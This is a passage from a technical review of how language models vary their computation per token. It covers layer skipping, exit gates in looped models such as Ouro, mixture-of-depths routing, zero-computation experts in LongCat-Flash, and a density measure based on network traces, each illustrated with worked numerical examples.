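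FlexiDepth (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) works this way in Llama-3-8B, with routers controlling the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) reports that FlexiDepth skipped 8 layers on average over 100 prompts. In an ordinary generation loop, it was 15% to 21% slower than the original model because the routing took more time than the skipping saved. The system introduced in *vSkipper* removes this slowdown when a server is busy. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports that FlexiDepth ran 89% of the layers on 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, so it skipped only about three and a half.

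Da and colleagues found that skipping layers lowered scores by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 8.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which suggests that some of the skipped layers were needed. Scores rose by 0.7 points on questions about a passage of text. *Dr.LLM* (2025) also reports that such methods often lose accuracy in order to save computation.

FlexiDepth also made the model more likely to get stuck repeating itself. On a random sample of 500 GSM8K prompts, the original model never got stuck, while FlexiDepth repeated its answer line over and over on 11 (2.2%). A few such cases greatly increase the total amount of text. In one run of 3,600 requests on a server, the average answer grew from 116 tokens to 330, and the number of answers that hit the length limit rose from 3 to 99. Da and colleagues always took the most likely token, so random sampling can't have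 caused the repetition. More plausibly, skipping changed the most likely token at a few points, and every later prediction then had the changed token in its context. This effect wouldn't show up in a test that examines one prediction at a time.

The router's decisions are also a doubtful guide to what each token needs. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* reports that SkipGPT, another method, ran 81% of the model's components after its router was trained, and 97% after the model was trained further with the router frozen. The further training had changed the activations that the router takes as input. The number of layers that run therefore depends on how well the router fits the model, as well as on how difficult the text is. But routers don't choose layers arbitrarily. Sikdar (2026), in *LayerRoute*, trained routers for a 24-layer Qwen model ten times, and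 the same nine middle layers became skippable each time. Whether the model skipped one of these layers depended on the input.

In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched for shortcuts directly instead of using a router. They tried many sequences of layers on each maths problem, in which each layer could run once, several times or not at all. A shorter sequence gave the right answer for 71.9% of the problems that a model already solved and 34.0% of those it had got wrong. Harder problems generally relied more on skipping or repeating layers.

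These figures show that shorter routes exist, but they don't show that the model can do without its other layers. The search had access to the right answers and made many attempts at each problem, so some of its successes may have been lucky. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on six models and confirmed that easier questions have shorter solutions and that harder ones need more repetition of layers. But when a sequence of layers corrected a wrong answer, undoing a single change to the sequence usually brought the error back. A small fixed set of sequences worked for many different questions. A router trained to pick a sequence for each question always ranked the ordinary forward pass first, once the prompt had made the answer format clear.

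### Do harder problems use more layers?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no evidence that models use their later layers more when a problem has more steps, as might be expected given that each step needs the result of the one before. The basic experiment skipped one layer and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the first half had large effects on later layers, while those in the second half had small ones. The second half still mattered for the output. Its layers seem to adjust the probabilities of the next token, mostly independently of one another.

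They then skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on the later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. So if one token could exit at layer 45 of 80 and another at layer 75, the second token's prediction needed more layers to settle, but those extra layers probably added little that later tokens would use.

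To compare problems, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

$d = \dfrac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later tokens. If layers 1, 2 and 3 have effects of 4, 2 and 2, the score is (4 + 4 + 6) / 8 = 1.75. The score rises when later layers matter more. They calculated it for maths problems of different difficulty and for questions that require different numbers of facts in sequence, with 20 examples at each level. It didn't rise with difficulty in either case. In a single arithmetic example, all the numbers remained important until the middle of the network, and the later steps of the calculation used no more depth than the earlier ones.

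Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion by comparing sentence completion, school maths and competition maths in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures is the layer at which the difference between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum. In the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter model, this was layer 60 for sentence completion, 57 for school maths and 59 for competition maths. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they came from. But the measure can be badly wrong. For one small model it gave layers 20, 1 and 24 on the same three tasks, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

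These are serious negative results about whole problems, but our question is about individual tokens. The written solution to a hard problem has hundreds of tokens, and most of them may be no harder to predict than the words of an easy solution. An average over all the tokens could stay flat as problems get harder, even if the few tokens that complete a difficult step needed many more layers.

Curth and colleagues avoided this by making the whole answer a single token. Their stories describe a chain of family relations and end with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the model has to combine the relations before it produces "daughter". They wrote 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten relations. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began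 to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

This is the best evidence here that a pretrained model uses more layers for a harder token, but it is limited. The models often failed on long chains, and a low accuracy curve can appear to start rising later simply because it is low. More layers also didn't always help. On the longest chains, Phi-4-Reasoning had up to 50% accuracy at its intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where its most likely token was often a blank to fill in. A rule that stopped only when an intermediate prediction matched the final output would therefore have used more layers and been less accurate on these chains.

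In a second experiment, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original activation at a single token and layer to see whether the original answer came back. This shows which tokens hold the information about the relation at each layer. In longer stories, the information generally started moving to other tokens at earlier layers. So a model can respond to a harder problem by starting at an earlier layer as well as by finishing at a later one, and exit depth only measures where it finishes.

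Training can make the depth a model uses depend more strongly on difficulty. When Curth and colleagues trained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the models solved longer chains at later layers but lost their general ability to model language. A lighter form of training, which changed only the attention parameters, preserved this ability but did not lead the models to solve longer chains at later layers. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps. Transformers can evidently learn to adjust depth to difficulty, but ordinary language training seems to produce only a weak form of this.

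### From layers to connections

Exit depth is a coarse measure because it counts whole layers. A prediction that needed only one attention head from every layer would have the last layer as its exit depth, although it used very little of the network. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) introduced computation density to measure how much of the network a prediction uses.

They treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the vectors at each token, before and after each part of a layer, and its edges are the connections that carry one vector into another. Attention at token $i$ becomes a sum with a separate term for every head $k$ and every token $j$ that the head reads:

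$\bar{h}_i^{\,\ell+1} = h_i^{\,\ell} + \sum_{k}\sum_{j}\phi^{\ell,k}(h_i^{\,\ell}, h_j^{\,\ell})$

Here $\phi^{\ell,k}$ is the vector that head $k$ brings from token $j$ to token $i$. Each such vector counts as one connection, as do the feed-forward network's output and each direct path that carries the residual stream past attention or the feed-forward network.

A trace is a part of this graph. To find one, Kervadec and colleagues start from the final vector at the last token and work backwards. They keep a connection if the absolute values of its vector's entries add up to at least a chosen threshold, and they set all other connections to zero. Then they compare the trace's prediction with the full model's, using the total variation distance:

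$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\lvert P_{\text{full}}(v) - P_{\text{trace}}(v)\rvert$

The distance is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose the full model is the weak one from earlier, which gives 43, 42, 33 and 44 probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the trace swaps the first two probabilities, the distance is ½ × (¼ + ¼) = ¼. The distance depends on the probability of every token, so a trace can get the most likely token right and still have a large error.

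A low threshold gives a large trace with a small error, and a high threshold does the opposite. Kervadec and colleagues use 15 thresholds and plot the error against the share of connections in the trace. The density is the area under this curve. Here are two hypothetical predictions with only four trace sizes:

| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
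| Error for a sparse prediction | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Error for a dense prediction | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 |

We get the area by multiplying the width of each interval by the average of the errors at its two ends, then adding the results. For the sparse prediction, the area is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.025, or about 0.19. For the dense one, it is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

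A prediction with a density of 0.5 can need half the connections or all of them for an exact match. It needs all of them if the error falls in a straight line and reaches zero only with the full network. It needs half if the error stays at 1 until half the connections are in place and then drops to zero. The area under the error curve is 0.5 in both cases.

### Which predictions are dense

Kervadec and colleagues tested 13 models from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text averaging 20 words. They measured one density per fragment, for the prediction that follows its last token. Most densities were near the middle of the range. On average, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, so no small set of connections accounted for nearly all of a prediction.

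How much of the network a prediction needs depends on how much of the prediction we want to preserve. In OLMo2-7B, traces with 30% of the connections were on average enough to recover the most likely token, but not the rest of the distribution. This may be why studies can remove so much of a network when they check only whether the answer is right. It is also consistent with the small savings Wei and colleagues found when they required all the scores to match.

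Density varied widely between fragments. One fragment, which ended "dates back to the 17th century. Then", where almost anything could follow, had a density of 0.8 in OLMo2-7B. The rankings of fragments by density partly matched across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 between two models. Since the models differ in their parameters and training data, some of the variation must come from the text.

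Uncertainty about the next token explains little of the variation in density. Density correlated positively with output entropy in every model, but the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.28, so entropy accounts for at most 8% of the variance in a linear fit. The correlation could be weak because a model can reach a confident answer either by recalling a cliché or by doing a calculation, or because density is a noisy measure. Either way, someone monitoring a model can't infer how dense its computation was from output entropy alone.

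In a second study, Kervadec and colleagues had five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continue 660 short prompts by 30 tokens each. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a word's density from how common the word is and how far into the text it comes. Rarer words had higher density in all five models. More context lowered the density in three models and made little difference in the other two.

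The result for rare words has a possible flaw. When a word consisted of several tokens, its density was that of its highest-density token. Rare words usually have more tokens, so their densities would tend to be higher even if the words were no harder. If three tokens had independent, normally distributed densities, the highest would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The densities within a word are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but comparing words with the same number of tokens would be more convincing.

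### How far to trust the density score

Choosing a trace by keeping the largest vectors takes only one run of the model, and it picks out connections that matter. In a check on 1,000 fragments, Kervadec and colleagues found that their traces reproduced OLMo2-7B's predictions better than random traces of the same size. Removing the connections in a trace also did more damage than removing random ones.

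A trace can beat a random choice and still be larger than necessary. A large vector can be irrelevant to the prediction, and a small one can decide between two close candidates. Large vectors can also cancel, as they do at the opening marker of a text. A trace that kept the early layers' enormous values but dropped part of what cancels them would have a large error, although leaving out both might do no harm. A better method of selection could therefore find smaller traces and lower densities, as Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge. The densities behind their finding that computation is generally dense are thus upper estimates.

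Setting the other connections to zero causes a separate problem, because it also removes any constant amount they contribute. Suppose 1,000 small connections each add 0.001 to the same number in the residual stream, whatever the text. They carry no information about the text, but setting them all to zero lowers that number by 1, which may push the activation outside the range that later layers normally receive. Replacing each connection's contribution with its average over many texts would change nothing in this example, and Kervadec and colleagues suggest this replacement as a possible improvement. The straight-line fall in error might look quite different with it, because the many small connections would no longer have to be kept just to supply a constant.

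The trace also includes processing at all the earlier tokens that contribute to the prediction, so a high density at "is" may come from processing at "17" and "26". An activation that gathers the results of that processing could have a high density even if little happened at its own position. To find out which activations hold more information, we would want to separate the processing at each token from the processing at earlier ones.

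The most serious difficulty is that density is a share of a graph that grows with the text. In a layer with 32 heads, a text of 20 tokens has 6,780 connections, of which 6,720 belong to attention. A text of 40 tokens has 26,360. Suppose the sparse prediction in the table, with a density of 0.19, came at the end of the shorter text. A prediction at the end of the longer text that needed the same number of connections to reach each level of error would have a density of 0.05. If it needed twice as many, its density would still be only 0.10.

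So the lower density with more context doesn't show that the models did less. In the second study, the texts grew from about 20 tokens to about 50, which makes the graph about six times as large. In the two models whose density hardly changed, the number of connections needed for a given error must therefore also have grown about sixfold. In the first study, the fragments differ in length, and a long fragment is long for every model, so length alone could explain some of the 0.48 correlation between models. We could check by comparing only fragments of equal length, or by multiplying each density by the size of its graph to get the number of connections. That number might rise with more context even where the density falls.

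## Models that choose how much computation to give each token

Some models learn during training to use more of their layers on some tokens than on others. We can estimate how much computation each prediction needed by recording which layers the model used, without removing any parts of it. But almost every design limits the model's choices in advance. It may let only a fixed number of tokens into a layer, or reward the model for spreading its choices out. A token can then get little computation because it needed little, or because the design forced the model to skip layers on some tokens.

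### Mixture-of-depths

In mixture-of-depths, which Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024, a layer processes only a fixed number k of the tokens in a text:

1. A router computes a score for each token, $r_i = w^\top x_i$, where $x_i$ is the token's vector and $w$ is a learned vector.
2. The layer selects the k tokens with the highest scores.
3. The selected tokens go through attention and the feed-forward network. The layer multiplies the result by the token's score and adds it to the token's vector.
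4. All other tokens bypass the layer and keep their vectors unchanged.

The multiplication in step 3 makes the router trainable. Training can't gradually adjust an all-or-nothing selection, but with the multiplication, a small change in a score changes the layer's output. Training can therefore raise the scores of tokens whose processing lowers the loss.

Suppose a layer can process only three of the nine tokens in "Last but not least, 17 plus 26 is", and the router selects "17", "26" and "is". Attention in this layer covers only these three, so "is" can bring in information about both numbers but has to get information about "plus" in another layer. This saves a lot of computation, because halving the number of tokens cuts the comparisons in attention to a quarter.

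Selecting the top k works in training, when the whole text is available, but causes a problem when the model writes text. Whether "17" is among the three highest depends on the scores at "26" and "is", which don't exist yet when the model has only reached "17". Raposo and colleagues tested two solutions. One adds a loss term that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the others, so 0.5 can serve as the cutoff. This changed the main training objective by 0.2% to 0.3%. The other trains a small separate network to predict from a token's own vector whether the layer would select it, which doesn't affect that objective. The predictions were soon at least 97% accurate, while always guessing "not selected" would be right 87.5% of the time at the best setting. Selection therefore depends almost entirely on the token and the text before it.

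Raposo and colleagues tried capacities from 12.5% to 95% of the tokens and got the best results with the lowest, 12.5%, in every other layer. The other layers processed every token. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 256 went through each limited layer and 1,792 bypassed it, so the average token used about 56% of the layers. A model of this kind with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. It also ran over 60% more training steps in the same time. The largest models in these experiments had 3 billion parameters.

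Random selection performed drastically worse than learned selection, so the choice of tokens matters. Some tokens went through every limited layer, and others bypassed nearly all of them. In a preliminary analysis, tokens that went through more layers tended to have higher output entropy. But Raposo and colleagues point out that difficulty can't be the only reason for selecting a token. Later tokens can't attend to a token in a layer that it bypassed, so the router may select an easy token because later predictions depend on it.

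Mohammed found similar patterns in his small character-level models. The router stopped processing earliest when the model had to copy the input, and later when it had to sort the input. In a passage of Shakespeare, spaces, punctuation and predictable characters got less computation than characters in the middle of words. He offers the passage as an illustration and leaves a count by token type to future work.

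### Ouro and its exit gate

The best-known looped model is Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained on 7.7 trillion tokens (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). Its smaller version has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and applies the whole stack up to four times, so a token can go through 24, 48, 72 or 96 layers.

After each pass, or step, a small component called an exit gate reads the token's activation and computes a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, given that the token has come this far. The share of exits at step t is this probability times the probability of not having stopped earlier:

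$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j)$

The last step takes whatever remains. Suppose the gate gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at the first three steps:

| Step | Probability of stopping, if reached | Share of exits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 4 | Always stops | 0.08 | 1.00 |

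The model stops at the first step where the running total reaches a threshold. This token stops at step 3 with a threshold of 0.9 and at step 2 with a threshold of 0.5. The rule uses no random draw, and whoever runs the model can trade accuracy for speed by lowering the threshold.

During pretraining, the model makes a prediction after every step, and the objective weights the surprisal $\ell_t$ of each prediction by its share of exits:

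$\sum_t p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$

The second term is a bonus for the entropy of the exit shares, not of the next token. Zhu and colleagues added it because without it the gate ends up always using the last step. Later steps usually predict a little better, so training shifts weight towards them. They then get more of the training signal and improve further, so training gives them still more weight.

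### What the entropy bonus does to an easy token

We can work out which exit shares minimise this objective at one token. If $\ell_t$ is the expected surprisal after step t, the answer is

$p_t \propto e^{-\ell_t/\beta}$

Ouro used β = 0.05 for most of its training. Suppose that each useful step lowers a token's surprisal by 0.5 nats and that any further steps change nothing. A perfectly flexible gate would then produce these exits:

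| Steps the token needs | Exit shares at steps 1 to 4 | Exit with a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Step 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Step 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Step 3 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Step 4 |

If a token gains nothing after the first step, the bonus spreads its exit probability evenly across the steps instead of letting it exit early. With this threshold, it stops at the same step as a token that needs twice as much computation.

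Real gates behave much like this. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with eight steps and β = 0.1. Steps five to eight each changed the surprisal by about 0.01 nats or less, yet the gate spread its exits evenly over steps four to eight. The formula predicts a nearly even spread, because a difference of 0.01 nats changes the ratio between two shares by only about 10%. In their larger model, OrbitLM, the average exit shares settled at 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30 and moved by less than 0.01 over the next 200 billion tokens. That stability was their goal, but it doesn't show that the gate had found the right depth for each token.

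Marchenko and colleagues also saw the opposite of the collapse that worried Zhu and colleagues. Early in training, with a weak entropy bonus, the gate learned to stop every token after the first step. The later steps then got almost no training signal, so they could not become useful. The average surprisal looked the same as in a healthy run, and the problem was visible only in the exit shares. Evidently a gate can settle on always stopping at the first step, or always at the last, for reasons that have little to do with how much computation the text requires.

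### Training the gate on measured improvement

Zhu and colleagues added a separate loss because the first objective never directly compares the benefit of another step with its cost. They froze the language model, so that training the gate couldn't alter its predictions, and measured how much each step had lowered the surprisal at each token:

$I_t = \max(0,\ \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t)$

They turned this improvement into a target probability of continuing,

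$w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big)$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a step lowered the surprisal by 0.1 nats, the target is 0.99. The loss penalises the gate both for stopping when the target is high and for continuing when it is low.

With the published constants, the effect is weak in the second case. Since the improvement can't be negative, the target never falls below σ(−0.25), or 0.44, even when a step brings no improvement. The gate therefore learns to continue almost certainly after a useful step, but to stop only slightly more often than not after a useless one. The loss also starts at step 2, so it doesn't directly train the decision to stop after the first step.

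On MMLU, the extra training raised accuracy from about 64% to 66% with an average of 2.5 steps. A much simpler rule, which stops once the activation changes by less than a set amount between steps, came within one or two percentage points of the trained gate.

More steps don't always help. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro trained for reasoning solved 70.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with three steps and 64.7% with four. With eight steps, twice as many as in most of its training, it solved 39%.

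### How well exits follow difficulty

The clearest numbers for individual tokens come from Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*. They took 200 competition maths problems with solutions and sorted the tokens by the output entropy of the original Ouro model. In both sizes of Ouro, the gate used more steps on more uncertain tokens:

| Model | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
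| Ouro 1.4B | 3.34 steps | 3.53 steps | 3.75 steps |
| Ouro 2.6B | 3.24 steps | 3.35 steps | 3.51 steps |

The models use more computation on harder tokens, but the differences are small. The smaller model predicted 74% of easy tokens correctly and 34% of hard ones, yet used only 12% more computation on the hard ones. High entropy doesn't prove that more computation would help. The next token may be a name that the text doesn't determine, in which case the model will be uncertain at any depth.

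Tang and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate predictions and a penalty for using more steps. In the larger model, the average number of steps for hard tokens fell from 3.51 to 2.28, while accuracy on them rose from 34.4% to 37.2%. So the hard tokens hadn't needed all of the original steps. The remaining gap between easy and hard tokens also isn't good evidence that the gate learned to treat them differently by itself, because the penalty was deliberately higher for tokens with low entropy.

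Mishra, Padres and colleagues found even less variation when they ran Ouro on a wide range of tests (*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, 2026). Nearly all tokens stopped at step 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and practically none stopped at step 1. Most tokens stopped at the same step as the token before them. In the versions trained for reasoning, a threshold of 0.3 stopped essentially every prompt token and about 80% of generated tokens at step 2. The entropy formula predicts this for tokens that need only one or two steps, although the weak training signal for stopping early may also contribute.

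Mishra and colleagues attribute the problem to applying the entropy bonus to every token separately. They tested applying it only to the average exit shares over a batch of text. If four tokens stop with certainty at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, their average is perfectly even, so they incur no penalty, whereas the original rule would give each token the largest possible penalty.

They trained small looped models of 160 million parameters with each rule on the same 20 billion tokens. With the penalty on the average, the gate became confident about individual tokens, and neighbouring tokens often stopped two or more steps apart. In the few samples they inspected, tokens such as commas and spaces stopped early. But when the penalty was strong from the beginning of training, the model learned to do all its computation in the first step and passed its activations through the later steps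 almost unchanged. The same text can therefore need one step or several, depending on the training schedule.

Stopping early also saved no computation in the original Ouro code. As with skipped layers, later tokens need the keys and values that stopping early would leave out, so the code ran all four steps and used the gate only to pick which prediction to keep. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens reuse the keys and values from the last step that each earlier token completed. This cut computation by up to 30% with no overall loss of accuracy.

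### Arithmetic problems with known difficulty

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, measured difficulty by the number of operations in an arithmetic expression, which gives an objective order from easy to hard, rather than by the model's own uncertainty. They generated expressions modulo 23 (where only the remainder after division by 23 counts) with up to ten operations, and trained small looped models to give the answer directly. The input didn't include the expression's length, so the model couldn't read the difficulty directly from it.

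Popescu and colleagues' main idea is to separate two roles of the exit gate. The gate determines when to stop and, through the exit shares, how much training each step gets. A bad result could therefore come from a poor stopping rule or from steps that never learned to produce useful predictions. So they trained some models without a gate, using fixed weights for the steps that were the same for every expression. They added a stopping rule only after training, such as stopping once the probability of the top answer passes a threshold.

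The models without a gate still developed intermediate predictions that reflected the difficulty of the expression. Simple confidence rules often matched or beat the learned gates. When Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates to them, the results suggested that the main problem was the effect of joint training on the intermediate steps, not overly simple gates. On six multiple-choice tests, Ouro's own gate was competitive with simple rules but not always the best.

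### Which tokens count as hard

Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, looked for hard tokens in Huginn, a looped model that repeats four of its layers 32 times. They ran all 32 steps at every token and tracked how the prediction developed. At most tokens, the top candidate's lead over the second grew steadily. They call a token hard if the model became confident too early and later tried to revise its prediction, which happened at 10% to 15% of tokens.

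In Huginn's answers to 600 school maths problems, the most frequent hard tokens were numerals, arithmetic operators, punctuation and words such as "So" and "The" that begin a new step of the reasoning. It is tempting to conclude that numbers are especially hard, but another of their experiments counts against this. It gives the shares of tokens as follows:

| Kind of token | Hard | Easy | Hard as a share of the kind |
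|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 10.7% | 89.0% | 10.7% |
| Numerals | 2.9% | 26.2% | 10.0% |
| Operators | 0.7% | 6.9% | 9.2% |

Numerals are common among the hard tokens because they are common in written arithmetic. They were no more likely to be hard than other tokens, and nine out of ten were easy. Many numerals probably repeat a number from the question or an earlier line, and only a few come from a new calculation.

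The hard tokens matter more for the final answer. When Yu and colleagues replaced easy tokens in correct solutions at random, 31% of the answers became wrong, compared with 53% when they replaced hard tokens. But this doesn't show that the hard tokens needed more steps. If a prediction keeps changing, extra computation may not settle it.

Whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer can matter as much as the kind of token. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Loops Cost the Same*, gave Huginn different numbers of steps for these two stages. On questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, it answered 24.3% exactly right with eight steps throughout. Keeping eight steps for most of the prompt but using 14 for the answer raised this to 30.3%, close to the 33.8% it reached with 32 steps throughout. A looped model made from OLMo gained little from extra steps, scoring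 38.0% with four and 38.5% with 32.

### Experts that do nothing

LongCat-Flash, a large deployed model, also varies its computation by token. The Chinese company Meituan released this 560-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in 2025. Its router picks twelve experts for every token. DeepSeek-V4's router also picks a fixed number, but some of the experts LongCat-Flash can pick are zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged. A token sent to eight ordinary experts and four zero-computation experts gets less computation than one sent to twelve ordinary experts.

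The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters per token, averaging about 27 billion. The two ends seem to be design limits rather than measurements of actual tokens. The difference of 12.7 billion, divided among twelve expert picks, is about 1.06 billion per pick, and adding eight picks to 18.6 billion gives the stated average. A token at the lower limit would pick only zero-computation experts in every layer and still use 59% as many parameters as one at the upper limit. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, a smaller model with the same mechanism, which uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters per token.

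During training, a controller steers the average toward eight ordinary experts per token. According to the technical report, the model would otherwise pick too few zero-computation experts, which would waste resources. The controller adds a bias to each ordinary expert's score, raising the bias when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many. After about 20 billion training tokens, the average stayed within 1% of the target.

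The number of ordinary experts varies from token to token, which the quota allows. If each of the twelve picks independently had a two-thirds chance of being an ordinary expert, that number would have a standard deviation of 1.6. The measured standard deviation rose to 3. The picks at one token therefore tend to be of the same kind, and the router gives some tokens much more computation than others.

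Meituan also compared two smaller models with equal average computation. One used eight ordinary experts at every token. The other picked twelve experts per token from a pool that included zero-computation experts, and on average eight of the twelve were ordinary. The second had a lower loss throughout training. This supports uneven allocation, but the second model could also combine its experts in more ways. Giving each token a random number of ordinary experts, with the same average and spread, would show how much of the gain came from sending computation to the right tokens.

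### Learned need or imposed quota

A mixture-of-depths layer with a capacity of 12.5% processes only one token in eight, so its selections would look just as uneven if every token in a text were equally demanding. During training, the cap also applies to each text separately, so a page of clichés gets the same total computation as a page of proofs. The selections can therefore at best rank the tokens within one text.

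The other designs impose different things:

| Design | What training fixes in advance | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-depths | The number of tokens in each limited layer | Which tokens get in |
| Ouro | A pull towards even exit shares at every token | How far each token departs from them |
| Mishra and colleagues' version | A pull towards set average exit shares | Which tokens stop early |
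| LongCat-Flash | The average number of ordinary experts | How many each token uses |
| Fixed step weights with a confidence rule | How much training each step gets | How quickly each prediction becomes confident |

Quotas can therefore exaggerate or understate the differences between tokens. A cap creates differences in computation even if all tokens need the same amount, while Ouro's bonus for each token reduces differences that do exist. Mishra and colleagues' rule doesn't force the model to treat tokens differently, but if all tokens were alike, the gate could sort them by any feature without penalty, as long as the average met the target.

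LongCat-Flash's tendency to avoid its zero-computation experts suggests that most tokens benefit at least slightly from more computation. If so, saying that a token "needs more" can only mean that it benefits more than other tokens do. A budget forces the model to make that comparison, so its choices can show which tokens need more computation than others but give little information about how much each token needs.

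Raposo and colleagues' random control helps isolate the effect of learned selection, because it keeps the cap but chooses tokens at random. But it may exaggerate that effect. The random scores unpredictably change which tokens each layer processes, so later layers can't adapt to the pattern. A fairer control would use a fixed rule, such as always skipping punctuation, or a router that receives only the token's position. Position is a concern, and *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), which combines this kind of routing with looped layers, measures how many positions the router consistently skips at the last step.

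We can compare exit gates with a random mix of fixed depths. On MMLU, the smaller Ouro model scored 60.4% with two steps and 66.7% with three. Randomly giving half the questions two steps and the other half three would average 2.5 steps and score about 63.6%. At that depth, Ouro's gate scored about 64% after ordinary pretraining, hardly better than the random mix. With the separate loss it scored about 66%, which is modest evidence that it had learned where steps help.

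The same calculation gives a mixed result for Mishra and colleagues' tests of this model. At an average of 2.63 steps, the model scored 66.2% on multiple-choice tests, against 66.0% for a random mix of two and three steps. On tests that require written answers, it scored 58.0%, against 51.4% for the random mix. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) similarly found that adaptive stopping beat fixed depth at every average depth on school maths problems, for both Ouro and Huginn. The Huginn result is stronger evidence here because Huginn stopped when its computation converged and had no exit gate with an entropy bonus.

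Even the gain on written answers has another possible explanation. Extra computation on a few tokens might help wherever they fall in a solution, since every later token can use the results. To test this, one could keep the number of tokens that exit at each step the same but shuffle which tokens in the solution exit when. If accuracy stayed the same, the gate's choices would be no evidence of which tokens need more computation.

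Popescu and colleagues' models without a gate come closest to separating how many steps a token needs from how many it is allotted. The training weights were the same for every expression, the difficulty was known in advance, and a stopping rule could have stopped every expression at the same step. Harder expressions still took longer to resolve. This is good evidence that a looped model can learn to need more steps for a harder token, but it comes from small models trained on one kind of problem.

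A similar test could be run on ordinary text by training a looped model with fixed step weights, running every step at every token, and recording how much each step lowers the surprisal. Zhu and colleagues already compute this improvement to train their gate. Averaging it over many tokens of the same kind would be more reliable than using single values, because a token's surprisal also depends on which word the writer happened to use. If the improvements stopped at different steps for different kinds of token, a quota could not be the cause. This test would not show whether the tokens that needed more steps also ended up with more information in their activations.

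## How many features are active at each token

Counting a sparse autoencoder's active features is a more direct way to compare activations, because the count comes from the activation itself and doesn't depend on how many layers produced it. If an autoencoder uses five features at a comma and fifty at a technical term, the activation at the technical term would seem to contain more information. But whoever trains the autoencoder chooses a rule for how many features can be active, and one popular rule gives every token the same number.

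### Rules for setting the count

Let $a_{ij}$ be the score that the encoder computes for feature $j$ at token $i$. A rule keeps some of these scores and sets the rest to zero. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats this as a budget problem: a batch of tokens has a limited number of places for active features, and the rule decides which tokens and features get them. Let $S_{ij}$ be 1 if the rule keeps a score and 0 if it doesn't. The active-feature count at token $i$ is then $\sum_j S_{ij}$, and the main rules are:

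| Rule | Formula | Scores that the rule keeps |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | $\sum_j S_{ij} = k$ for every token | The k highest at each token |
| BatchTopK and mutual choice | $\sum_i \sum_j S_{ij} = nk$ | The nk highest in a batch of n tokens |
| Feature choice | $\sum_i S_{ij} = m_j$ for every feature | The $m_j$ highest for each feature |
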